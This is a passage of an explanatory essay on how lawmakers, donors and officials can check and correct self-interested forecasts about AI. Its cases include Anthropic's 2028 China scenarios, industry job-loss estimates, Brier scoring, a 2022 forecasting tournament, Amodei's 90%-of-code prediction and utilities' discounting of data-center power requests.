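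## Checking forecasts offered to lawmakers and donors

A company that misleads its shareholders may have to pay them damages, but one that gives Congress a mistaken forecast usually loses only some credibility, and by the time that happens its proposal may be law. A research group that persuades a donor with a mistaken forecast risks no more than that. Papers for lawmakers and donors also tend to present a forecast and a request together, so a reader who finds the danger convincing can feel committed to the proposed remedy.

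A reader can separate the two in four steps:

1. Write the forecast as one sentence with a date and a probability, leaving a blank wherever the author gave none.
2. Write down the request, and what the author would gain if it succeeded.
3. Ask whether a sensible person could believe the forecast and still refuse the request. If so, look for the missing step.
4. Ask whether a sensible person could reject the forecast and still grant the request. If so, the argument about the forecast matters less than it seems.

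### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes of the AI competition between the United States and China. It came out on May 14, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

In the first outcome, American officials tighten the controls on advanced chips. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, officials don't act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing uses them for hacking and repression, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

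This is a conditional forecast, which is more than the National Security Commission on AI gave Congress, but it omits both probabilities. The closest Anthropic comes to giving one is a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as the breakaway opportunity for American AI, which nobody could score. The forecast also leaves out most of the possible outcomes.

| American lead in 2028 | If Washington tightens controls | If it doesn't |
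|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 months | First outcome | Missing |
| Between a few months and 12 | Missing | Missing |
| A few months | Missing | Second outcome |
| None, because China is ahead | Missing | In the introduction only |

Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months", so in model quality the second outcome is roughly a continuation of the present. The full description of that outcome has Chinese companies still slightly behind, but the introduction has them "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". A lawmaker who reads only the first page would come away with a more alarming forecast than the one in the full description.

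The missing middle row is quite plausible even with tighter controls. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that the United States would then have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. On the trend that Aschenbrenner extended, effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so an elevenfold advantage is worth

log₁₀ 11 ≈ 1.04 years

or about 12 and a half months, the very bottom of Anthropic's range. If three American labs split their country's computing power equally while China put all of its own into one project, each American lab would have 11 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 times as much, worth about seven months. This is a rough calculation. It ignores Anthropic's argument that labs with more computing power also discover better methods, and China has shown little sign of pooling its chips. But a lead of seven months would fit neither outcome.

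### Whether the requests follow

Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against the distillation of American models, possibly including a law that makes the practice clearly illegal, and continued government promotion of American AI exports.

The request about chips follows if Anthropic is right about why Chinese labs have stayed close with so little computing power. Anthropic credits their talent but thinks they depend on smuggled or rented chips and on distillation, in which case closing those routes would lengthen the lead. The same controls would achieve much less if Chinese researchers' own methods explain most of the progress, and Chan gives those methods some of the credit.

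Granting the request about distillation would protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitations, and a lawmaker could support it without believing any forecast about 2028. Promoting exports has little to do with the length of the lead, and it works against the request about chips. Chinese companies already train models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and more exports would give them more chips to rent unless Congress closes that route first.

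Anthropic also argues that a close race would push labs to release models without prudent testing, and that a long lead would give democracies time to set rules. But it requests nothing that would make American labs use that time for safety, though its argument calls for such a measure.

### Ding's objections and Anthropic's best case

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of Anthropic's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. His most important objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could turn a new AI capability into a working weapon in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI also takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own chip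 industry, and export controls may encourage it to do so.

He also doubts that China would put its models to use faster than the United States, as Anthropic's second outcome requires. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He objects to the choice between an all-American and an all-Chinese system, because companies already mix the two. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

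Ding's complaint that Anthropic keeps moving its date is weaker. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. The new paper is about 2028, but Anthropic says it expects such systems "to have arrived" by then, so a system that arrived in 2027 would fit both statements. The complaint will be fair if no such system has arrived by the end of 2027.

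Some of Ding's concessions help Anthropic's case. He accepts that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give Beijing early access to a model like Claude Mythos, and that chip controls might be worth the harm they do to cooperation on safety. He also grants that AI could spread faster than electricity did if it speeds up its own development. One reader replied that he gives this possibility a single sentence. It deserves more, because Anthropic's argument for urgency depends on it. Ding also has a stake, since slow adoption is the theme of his book.

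Anthropic's best argument for chip controls doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Executives at Chinese labs say the chip shortage is a main constraint, though they have some reason to play it down because it suggests that the controls work. If smuggling on this scale is supplying Chinese labs, stopping it could be worthwhile even if powerful AI is ten years away.

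This case is weaker if controls also speed up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, while Chan thinks the controls drove much of the effort. Nvidia's interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, since it would sell more chips without the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025. A lawmaker should hear from both companies, and from people like Chan and Ding who sell neither chips nor models.

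### The same race, used against regulation

Anthropic used the race with China to argue for stricter rules on chips, while OpenAI had used it in March 2025 to argue for fewer rules on AI. In its response to a White House call for proposals for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked the government to shield companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal agencies from state laws on the safety of advanced models, and to adopt a copyright policy that would let AI companies keep training on copyrighted work.

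The gap between American and Chinese models did narrow, as forecast, but the request about copyright doesn't follow from that. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost "fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American labs were already training on copyrighted work when the Chinese lab DeepSeek caught up with several of their models, so copyright can't explain why the gap narrowed. Losing fair use might still hurt American labs, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much.

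Its case against state laws relied on a count of 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most state bills never pass, and a count of proposals doesn't measure what any of them would cost.

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and found that the companies disagreed about regulation and how best to thwart China. If companies can cite the same race with China to support such different requests, the race alone can't justify any one of them.

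OpenAI's example of a harmful state law was California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. The bill would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). The tech industry called it an innovation killer, and OpenAI predicted that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Legislators passed it anyway, 49 to 15 in the Assembly (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024).

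When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he relied partly on a different forecast. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That concern could just as easily justify a broader bill. His other objection, that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems, better supports a veto. Neither objection shows whether the industry's prediction of an exodus influenced him.

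The veto makes that prediction impossible to score. California passed a milder law on advanced AI in 2025, and the large labs have stayed, but that is weak evidence of what a stricter law would have done.

### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

Opponents of SB 24-205, a Colorado law that regulated AI that companies use for important decisions such as hiring, gave numerical forecasts of its economic effects. Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group whose stated mission rests on belief in free enterprise, projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output by 2030 because of the law. A business-side article from the Colorado Chamber (2026) cites another estimate of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion lost.

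The institute separately calculated that the cost to companies of complying when they use AI in personnel decisions would mean 1,480 fewer jobs, under 4% of the total. Much of the rest seems to depend on a projection that the law would lower productivity in Colorado by 1%. Readers can test the headline figure by asking for the evidence behind that projection.

The US Chamber of Commerce then applied the 1% fall in productivity nationwide. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, reports that a national law with the same effect could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. When the Chamber modeled only a slowdown in small businesses' AI investment, it estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs. The $53.7 billion figure is hard to interpret. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so a 1% fall in productivity across the whole economy would reduce GDP by about $300 billion a year.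 Lawmakers need to know whether the 1% applies to only part of the economy or the model offsets most of the loss.

Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. That forecast can't be scored either, and forecasts like it may have contributed to the replacement.

The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, forecast $561 billion of extra federal revenue if Congress overrode state AI laws. The estimates it cites for AI's effect on annual GDP range from around $660 billion to $5.3 trillion, a factor of eight, so the evidence can't support a revenue figure as precise as $561 billion. Even a correct forecast of what AI will add to GDP would not show how much of that gain state laws would prevent.

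### The committees

Companies and their executives also try to help elect sympathetic members of Congress by funding super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

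Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend its money on elections.

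The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the candidate the industry had spent the most on in a competitive general election race also lost. By then, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

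A lawmaker can compare forecasts from the two networks, as a careful reader could have compared the Army's and the Air Force's missile estimates, because their interests differ. But the networks' best-known backers share an assumption, as the missile estimators did. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell Washington that the United States is in a close race with China for powerful AI, although Beijing's published plans barely mention AGI. Someone who hears only from these two networks will rarely hear anyone question that assumption.

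### Risk forecasts paid for by grants

Groups that warn about AI's dangers need money too, and much of it has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, and probably supplied more than half of the field's charitable money for much of the past decade. Its grantees include CSET, Transformer, the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agreement among these four therefore doesn't give a lawmaker four independent judgments.

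The funder, Open Philanthropy, also has ties to the AI lab Anthropic. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has reportedly moved the stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Funding can bias the field even if no one distorts a forecast. A funder that chooses projects by how serious a danger looks will fund disproportionately many overestimates, for the reason Eliasson and Fosgerau gave about roads and railways. People who conclude that the danger is small are also likely to move on to other work, and few funders would pay them to keep writing about it.

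Some of the evidence points the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, a low estimate that a fearful funder would not have welcomed. The AI experts in the tournament said 3%. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy itself, put the median date for AI that transforms the world at about 2050, later than a funder seeking alarming forecasts would have wanted. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

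The same four steps apply to these groups. The institute's biosecurity forecast does well on them because it gave the risk with and without the safeguards. A report that gives only a probability of catastrophe to support a request for a research budget does badly, because the reader can't tell how much the research would lower that probability.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI also took money from a lab without disclosing it at first. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems so hard that the best models solved fewer than 2%. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

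In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that it was a mistake not to disclose the partnership with OpenAI sooner. Epoch's contract had barred it from doing so until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was keeping some back as a check.

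When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured a score of about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had used a version with more computing power in December and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But anyone who expected the released product to match the 25% reported in December was wrong by more than a factor of two. Readers of a benchmark result should find out who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the answers, and who ran the test.

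The AI Now Institute lists FrontierMath among the narrow tests that labs use to suggest they are close to AGI. More broadly, it criticizes the promise of AGI as a sales argument.

### Whether AGI and its dangers are a sales pitch

An early version of this suspicion came from inside the AI safety community. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *The AI Timelines Scam*. The essay described an unnamed organization that expected AGI within about 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI sooner. Taylor thought the most likely explanation was a lie. She argued that forecasts of early AGI attract more funding, and compared them with the missile gap and the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project. She presented this as her sincere opinion,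 with suggestive evidence but not proof.

The AI Now Institute thinks the prospect of AGI serves the market in a similar way, because as long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger models, and any cost of building them can look small beside the expected benefits. The institute says warnings of extinction have the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. Anthropic's 2028 paper, which appeared later, fits that description fairly well.

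Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such promises last. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilization at some unspecified time can't disappoint anyone yet. This describes many statements about AGI well, but it applies equally to true promises that haven't yet been fulfilled, so readers can't use it to identify the false ones.

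In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction as marketing. If such warnings sold AI, the richest technology companies should have been the loudest, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia played the danger down, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. The warnings came mainly from Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, and he talked about extinction less as the company grew. Google, OpenAI and Meta also fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, although a company that wanted to be feared might have welcomed it.

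This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence about individual companies, because a start-up needs a dramatic story more than Microsoft does. Altman's record also fits someone who used warnings of danger to attract money and staff, then dropped them once they became inconvenient. Lovely himself thought OpenAI had benefited most from the hype, though he guessed that Altman had believed his warnings in 2015.

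Progress since 2019 counts against the theory that forecasts of early AGI were mainly a trick. The forecast that Taylor doubted runs to about 2039, so nobody can score it yet. But in 2019 the best language models could write a few convincing paragraphs. By April 2026 Claude Mythos could find weaknesses in software and chain them together by itself, and Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. A donor who had put off preparing for rapid progress because the people predicting it needed money would have made a serious mistake.

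Taylor was right that the incentive existed, and right to distrust reasons that nobody outside could examine, but she was wrong to treat the incentive as evidence about the technology. People who now dismiss Anthropic's warnings because the company sold shares make the same error, as do people who dismiss Ding because he has a book to defend.

### An index without lab money

One response is to buy forecasts from someone the labs don't pay. The company Q16 publishes Frontier Watch, which uses measurements of AI capabilities and expert judgment to estimate how far AI has progressed toward superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q16 advertises its independence, since it builds no advanced models and none of its own funding rounds depends on when superintelligence is expected.

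Q16 sells a paid tier, "Pro", that includes the analysis behind the number. The person behind the index disclosed this and argued that it gives Q16 a reason to be accurate rather than to favor any particular date. That is partly right, because subscribers may leave if the index looks silly. But people would have little reason to subscribe to an index that stayed at the same level for three years, so Q16 gains if the number moves and readers find the movement worrying.

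Q16 says that a real forecast needs a checkable definition and a date by which it can fail, and that "AGI by" some year is often only marketing. But its own index has no date, and it admits that it has not defined the end point precisely. If the index stands at 0.6 next year, no event could show that it should have been 0.4. Q16 also describes the first readings as preliminary and its pool of experts as small.

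## Correcting a forecast by its maker's record

Unlike Q16's index, a forecast with a date and a checkable outcome can become a scored forecast, meaning that somebody grades it by a fixed rule. A reader who collects several scored forecasts from one source can see how far they missed and in which direction, and adjust the next one instead of ignoring it. This is worth doing for an AI lab's forecasts because the lab may have both the best information and the strongest reason to exaggerate.

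An adjustment for interest works only if interested forecasters miss in a consistent direction. In AI the evidence on this is thin and mixed.

### The Brier score

The usual rule for grading a probability comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions. Zero is perfect, and 1 means being certain and wrong every time. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

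Suppose a consultant gives a 70% chance that an AI model will pass a certain exam by December. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it fails, 0.7² = 0.49. If 70% is the true chance, the consultant can expect

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but says 90% to please a client has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from saying 70%. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, so exaggerating in either direction tends to worsen their record.

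Scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, since everyone scores well on easy ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested AI models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models "ostensibly" had better Brier scores than the human crowd, but they did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

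### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates in the previous section. Over four months in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on those subjects. Participants worked in teams and were rewarded for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

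By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
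| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When these forecasts are graded as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. The superforecasters, who had no stake in AI, did worse than the experts, whose careers depended on it.

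But all four events happened, so anyone who expected a lot from AI would score well on this sample, and a salesman who gave every event a 100% chance would score perfectly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts' higher expectations made them less accurate on other questions, such as those about climate. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million.

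In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A reader who lowered every expert forecast to correct for enthusiasm would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI ones worse.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

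The tournament can't settle who is right about the distant future. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. By Hadshar's count, only five to nine AI experts answered the questions about AGI. The superforecasters' answers also changed with the wording. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey just afterwards, which defined AGI as AI able to replace human labor cheaply, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

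### Later scores

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters in these contests underestimated progress by the widest margin, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also relies on Steinhardt, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. It is therefore unclear who did worst at first, but both reviews agree that nearly everyone guessed too low.

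AI researchers as a whole have been slow in their forecasts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

Even the trend, which nobody beat in the tournament, has recently been too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can finish half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. In early 2025 the best figure was about an hour and a half, and it had been doubling every seven months. Another year at that rate would have given

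1.5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 4.9 hours

A year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the 2026 essay by Clark and Favaro.

Forecasts of what people can do with AI have missed in the other direction. In the laboratory trial described earlier, far fewer novices with chatbots completed the core tasks than forecasters had expected. AI labs' own forecasts are sometimes too low as well, as Anthropic's revenue projection for 2026 was by a wide margin. Across these cases, the direction of the error is easier to predict from what was being forecast than from who made the forecast. Test scores were higher than expected, while effects on people's work tended to be lower.

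### Ninety percent of the code

AI labs rarely make forecasts that can be checked soon. Amodei made one in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months.

He didn't say whose code. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of all code, in an article about threats to programmers' jobs. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assessed it on a more lenient reading, as a forecast about Anthropic alone. About seven months after the interview, it estimated that AI was writing roughly half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and 90% only on a minority of teams.

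By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists repeated that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams, but "not uniformly".

The share kept rising, but Anthropic counted it in different ways. In January, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) treated the forecast as fulfilled. Four months later, Clark and Favaro gave a lower figure, over 80% of merged lines as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. They explained in a footnote that the higher figures from Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code. They also called their own count conservative, because other software had generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

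Anthropic's prospectus then put Claude's share of the company's code at over 90% for September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company doesn't say what it counts as a contribution. The definition may have changed since May. Clark and Favaro wrote that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The prospectus put the multiple at over 45 for the third quarter. Output could have grown more than fivefold in three months, but a broader count could also explain the jump.

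If the two counts are comparable, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he made it. He had said it would take six months at most. On the looser count, it may have come true by January 2026, about four months late.

Redwood reads Amodei's original statement as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. That gets a Brier score of 0.65² ≈ 0.42, which is poor. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold scores 0.95, which is worse. One question each is too few to rank them, but Amodei was wrong by about a year in the direction that suited his company, while the superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were wrong by more in the other direction.

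No one has published a comparable count for the wider industry. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store code, with activity by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, but that measures only whether a project uses agents at all. Clark and Favaro give a better clue in a footnote, where they report that GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

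If people had gone on making changes at the 2025 rate of about 19 million a week, the increase would account for

(275 − 19) ÷ 275 ≈ 93%

of the weekly total. AI probably produced most of that increase, so the forecast may have come true for code on GitHub as well, about a year late. But AI already made some of the changes in 2025, one commit can be a single line or a thousand, and companies keep a lot of code elsewhere. Nor would a 90% share mean that programmers had become ten times as productive. Redwood guessed that at Anthropic in 2025 even that share would have less than doubled engineers' output, because AI makes it cheap to write code of little value.

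### Shifting a forecast by its reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past forecasts whose errors can correct a new one. The correction has four steps.

1. Collect past forecasts of the same kind of thing, made at a similar stage by people in a similar position. Include the ones that turned out well.
2. Divide each outcome by its forecast. A project that cost £150 million against a budget of £100 million gets 1.5.
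3. Put the ratios in order, to see the spread as well as the middle.
4. Multiply the new forecast by the middle ratio for a best guess, or by a higher one if an overrun would do more harm than an overestimate.

Britain's Treasury put a version of this into its guidance in 2003. Before asking for money, departments had to raise their estimates by percentages that came from a study of 50 large public projects. These are the starting figures:

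| Type of project | Added to cost | Added to construction or delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and software development | 200% | 54% |

An AI system for a government department belongs in the last row. Suppose officials say one will cost £100 million, take 24 months and bring benefits worth £250 million. The corrected cost is £100 million × (1 + 2.00) = £300 million, and the corrected time is 24 × 1.54 ≈ 37 months. The cost now exceeds the benefits, so the project no longer looks worthwhile.

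The department can reduce the percentage by showing that it has dealt with the causes of past overruns. If it persuades the Treasury that it has removed 40% of the problem, the addition falls from 200% to 120%, the estimated cost falls to £220 million, and the project is worthwhile again. The decision now depends on the 40%, and the people who want the money make the first estimate of that figure. But an outsider can examine a list of specific causes more easily than a claim that the project will cost £100 million.

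Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport department in 2004 covers the fourth step. Based on earlier road projects, a road estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance. Which figure to use depends on how serious an overrun would be for the person deciding.

### Requests for data center electricity

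Utilities have to plan for AI using forecasts from the developers who want the power. A developer loses little by requesting too much, and may request power for the same data center from several utilities, then build wherever it can connect first. If each utility then forecasts honestly from the requests it received, adding up their forecasts counts the same data center several times.

In its 2025 long-term forecast, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, planned for about half the power that prospective data centers had requested, because those already running drew about half of what they had requested. It also assumed that the new ones would start about six months late. A request for 1,000 megawatts from January 2028 became about 500 megawatts from July.

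With this and other adjustments, the forecast of peak demand in 2031 fell from about 218 gigawatts to about 145. The Texas record at the time was about 85.5 gigawatts, so the adjustments removed about 55% of the expected growth. In the corrected forecast, demand still rose 70% above the record within a few years. A regulator who had dismissed the developers' figures as sales talk would have planned for far too little demand.

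Forecasts by people who aren't asking for a grid connection offer a separate check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030. Anyone will be able to score that forecast because it gives a number and a date.

### When past errors mislead

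Few comparable cases exist for AI. In January 2025, Amodei forecast AI smarter than almost all people by the end of 2027 at the latest, about 36 months ahead. His code forecast is the closest thing to a precedent, and a reader can use it to correct the 2027 date in two ways. The code forecast came true 8 to 12 months after the last date he gave, and adding that delay to the end of 2027 gives the second half of 2028. It also took 2.3 to 3 times as long as he had allowed, and stretching 36 months by the same ratio gives 2032 to 2034. One past case gives no reason to prefer either method.

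Amodei's other statements don't settle which correction is right. In 2023 he said that a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, which has held up fairly well. In 2026 he described progress as roughly what he had expected, give or take a year or two. That fits the shorter correction, though he was judging his own forecasts. In Redwood's post, the author's median date for full automation of research engineering at the leading lab is early 2032. That is close to the longer correction, though the milestone is narrower.

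Redwood also worried that criticizing Amodei's forecast would discourage executives from making precise ones. If readers correct only the forecasts that have dates, a careful sponsor will stop giving dates. Readers can avoid rewarding this by giving no weight to forecasts that cannot be proved wrong.

Sponsors can also learn the size of the correction. Suppose two developers each need 100 megawatts, but one asks for 100 and the other asks for 300. Together they use 200 of the 400 megawatts they requested, so the operator halves every request. The honest developer now gets 50 and the other gets 150. Next time the honest developer also asks for 300, the two use 200 of 600, and the operator must cut requests to a third. A uniform discount penalizes honest forecasters, so discounts work better when they are based on each forecaster's own record.

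Making exaggeration expensive also helps. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of their grid connection and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. If the law deters speculative requests, the old habit of halving every figure will correct too much.

The worst error is to correct a forecast in the wrong direction. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centers, which used 61 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006, might use more than 100 billion by 2011. They probably used between 67 and 86 billion in 2010, and their use then stayed roughly flat for several years because servers and cooling became more efficient.

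Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory learned from the 2007 forecast, which had been too high, and in 2016 projected about 73 billion kilowatt-hours for 2020. Their later estimates were 76 billion for 2018 and 176 billion for 2023. By then, anyone still lowering each new forecast because of the 2007 one was making the error worse.

Forecasts of AI test scores carry the same danger. For most of the past five years, readers who lowered a forecast of the next benchmark result because the forecaster had an interest made it less accurate. Readers should therefore keep separate records of forecasts about capabilities, effects on people's work, and money or electricity, and check whether the latest errors are still in the same direction as the old ones.

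Often the reader doesn't need to know exactly how much to correct a forecast. Suppose a lab tells the energy minister from the earlier example that there is a 40% chance of an AI-assisted attack on the grid. Halving that gives 20%, which is still above the 10% at which protection is worth buying. The decision would change only if the minister cut the forecast by more than three-quarters, and the minister can check whether the lab's record justifies a cut that large.

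## Commissioning a forecast that can change a decision

A minister who can't decide how much to discount a lab's forecast of 40% can commission a new forecast instead. Most of the faults in earlier forecasts came from choices sponsors made before any forecaster started work, so an official, board or funder commissioning a new one can often avoid repeating them.

### Seven choices, in order

The order matters because people find it hard to agree on fair terms once they have seen a number.

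1. State the decision and the threshold. Write down who decides, by when, between which options, and at what probability they would switch. Sign it and leave a copy with somebody outside the office, such as an auditor. A sponsor who can't name a result that would change the decision should keep the money.

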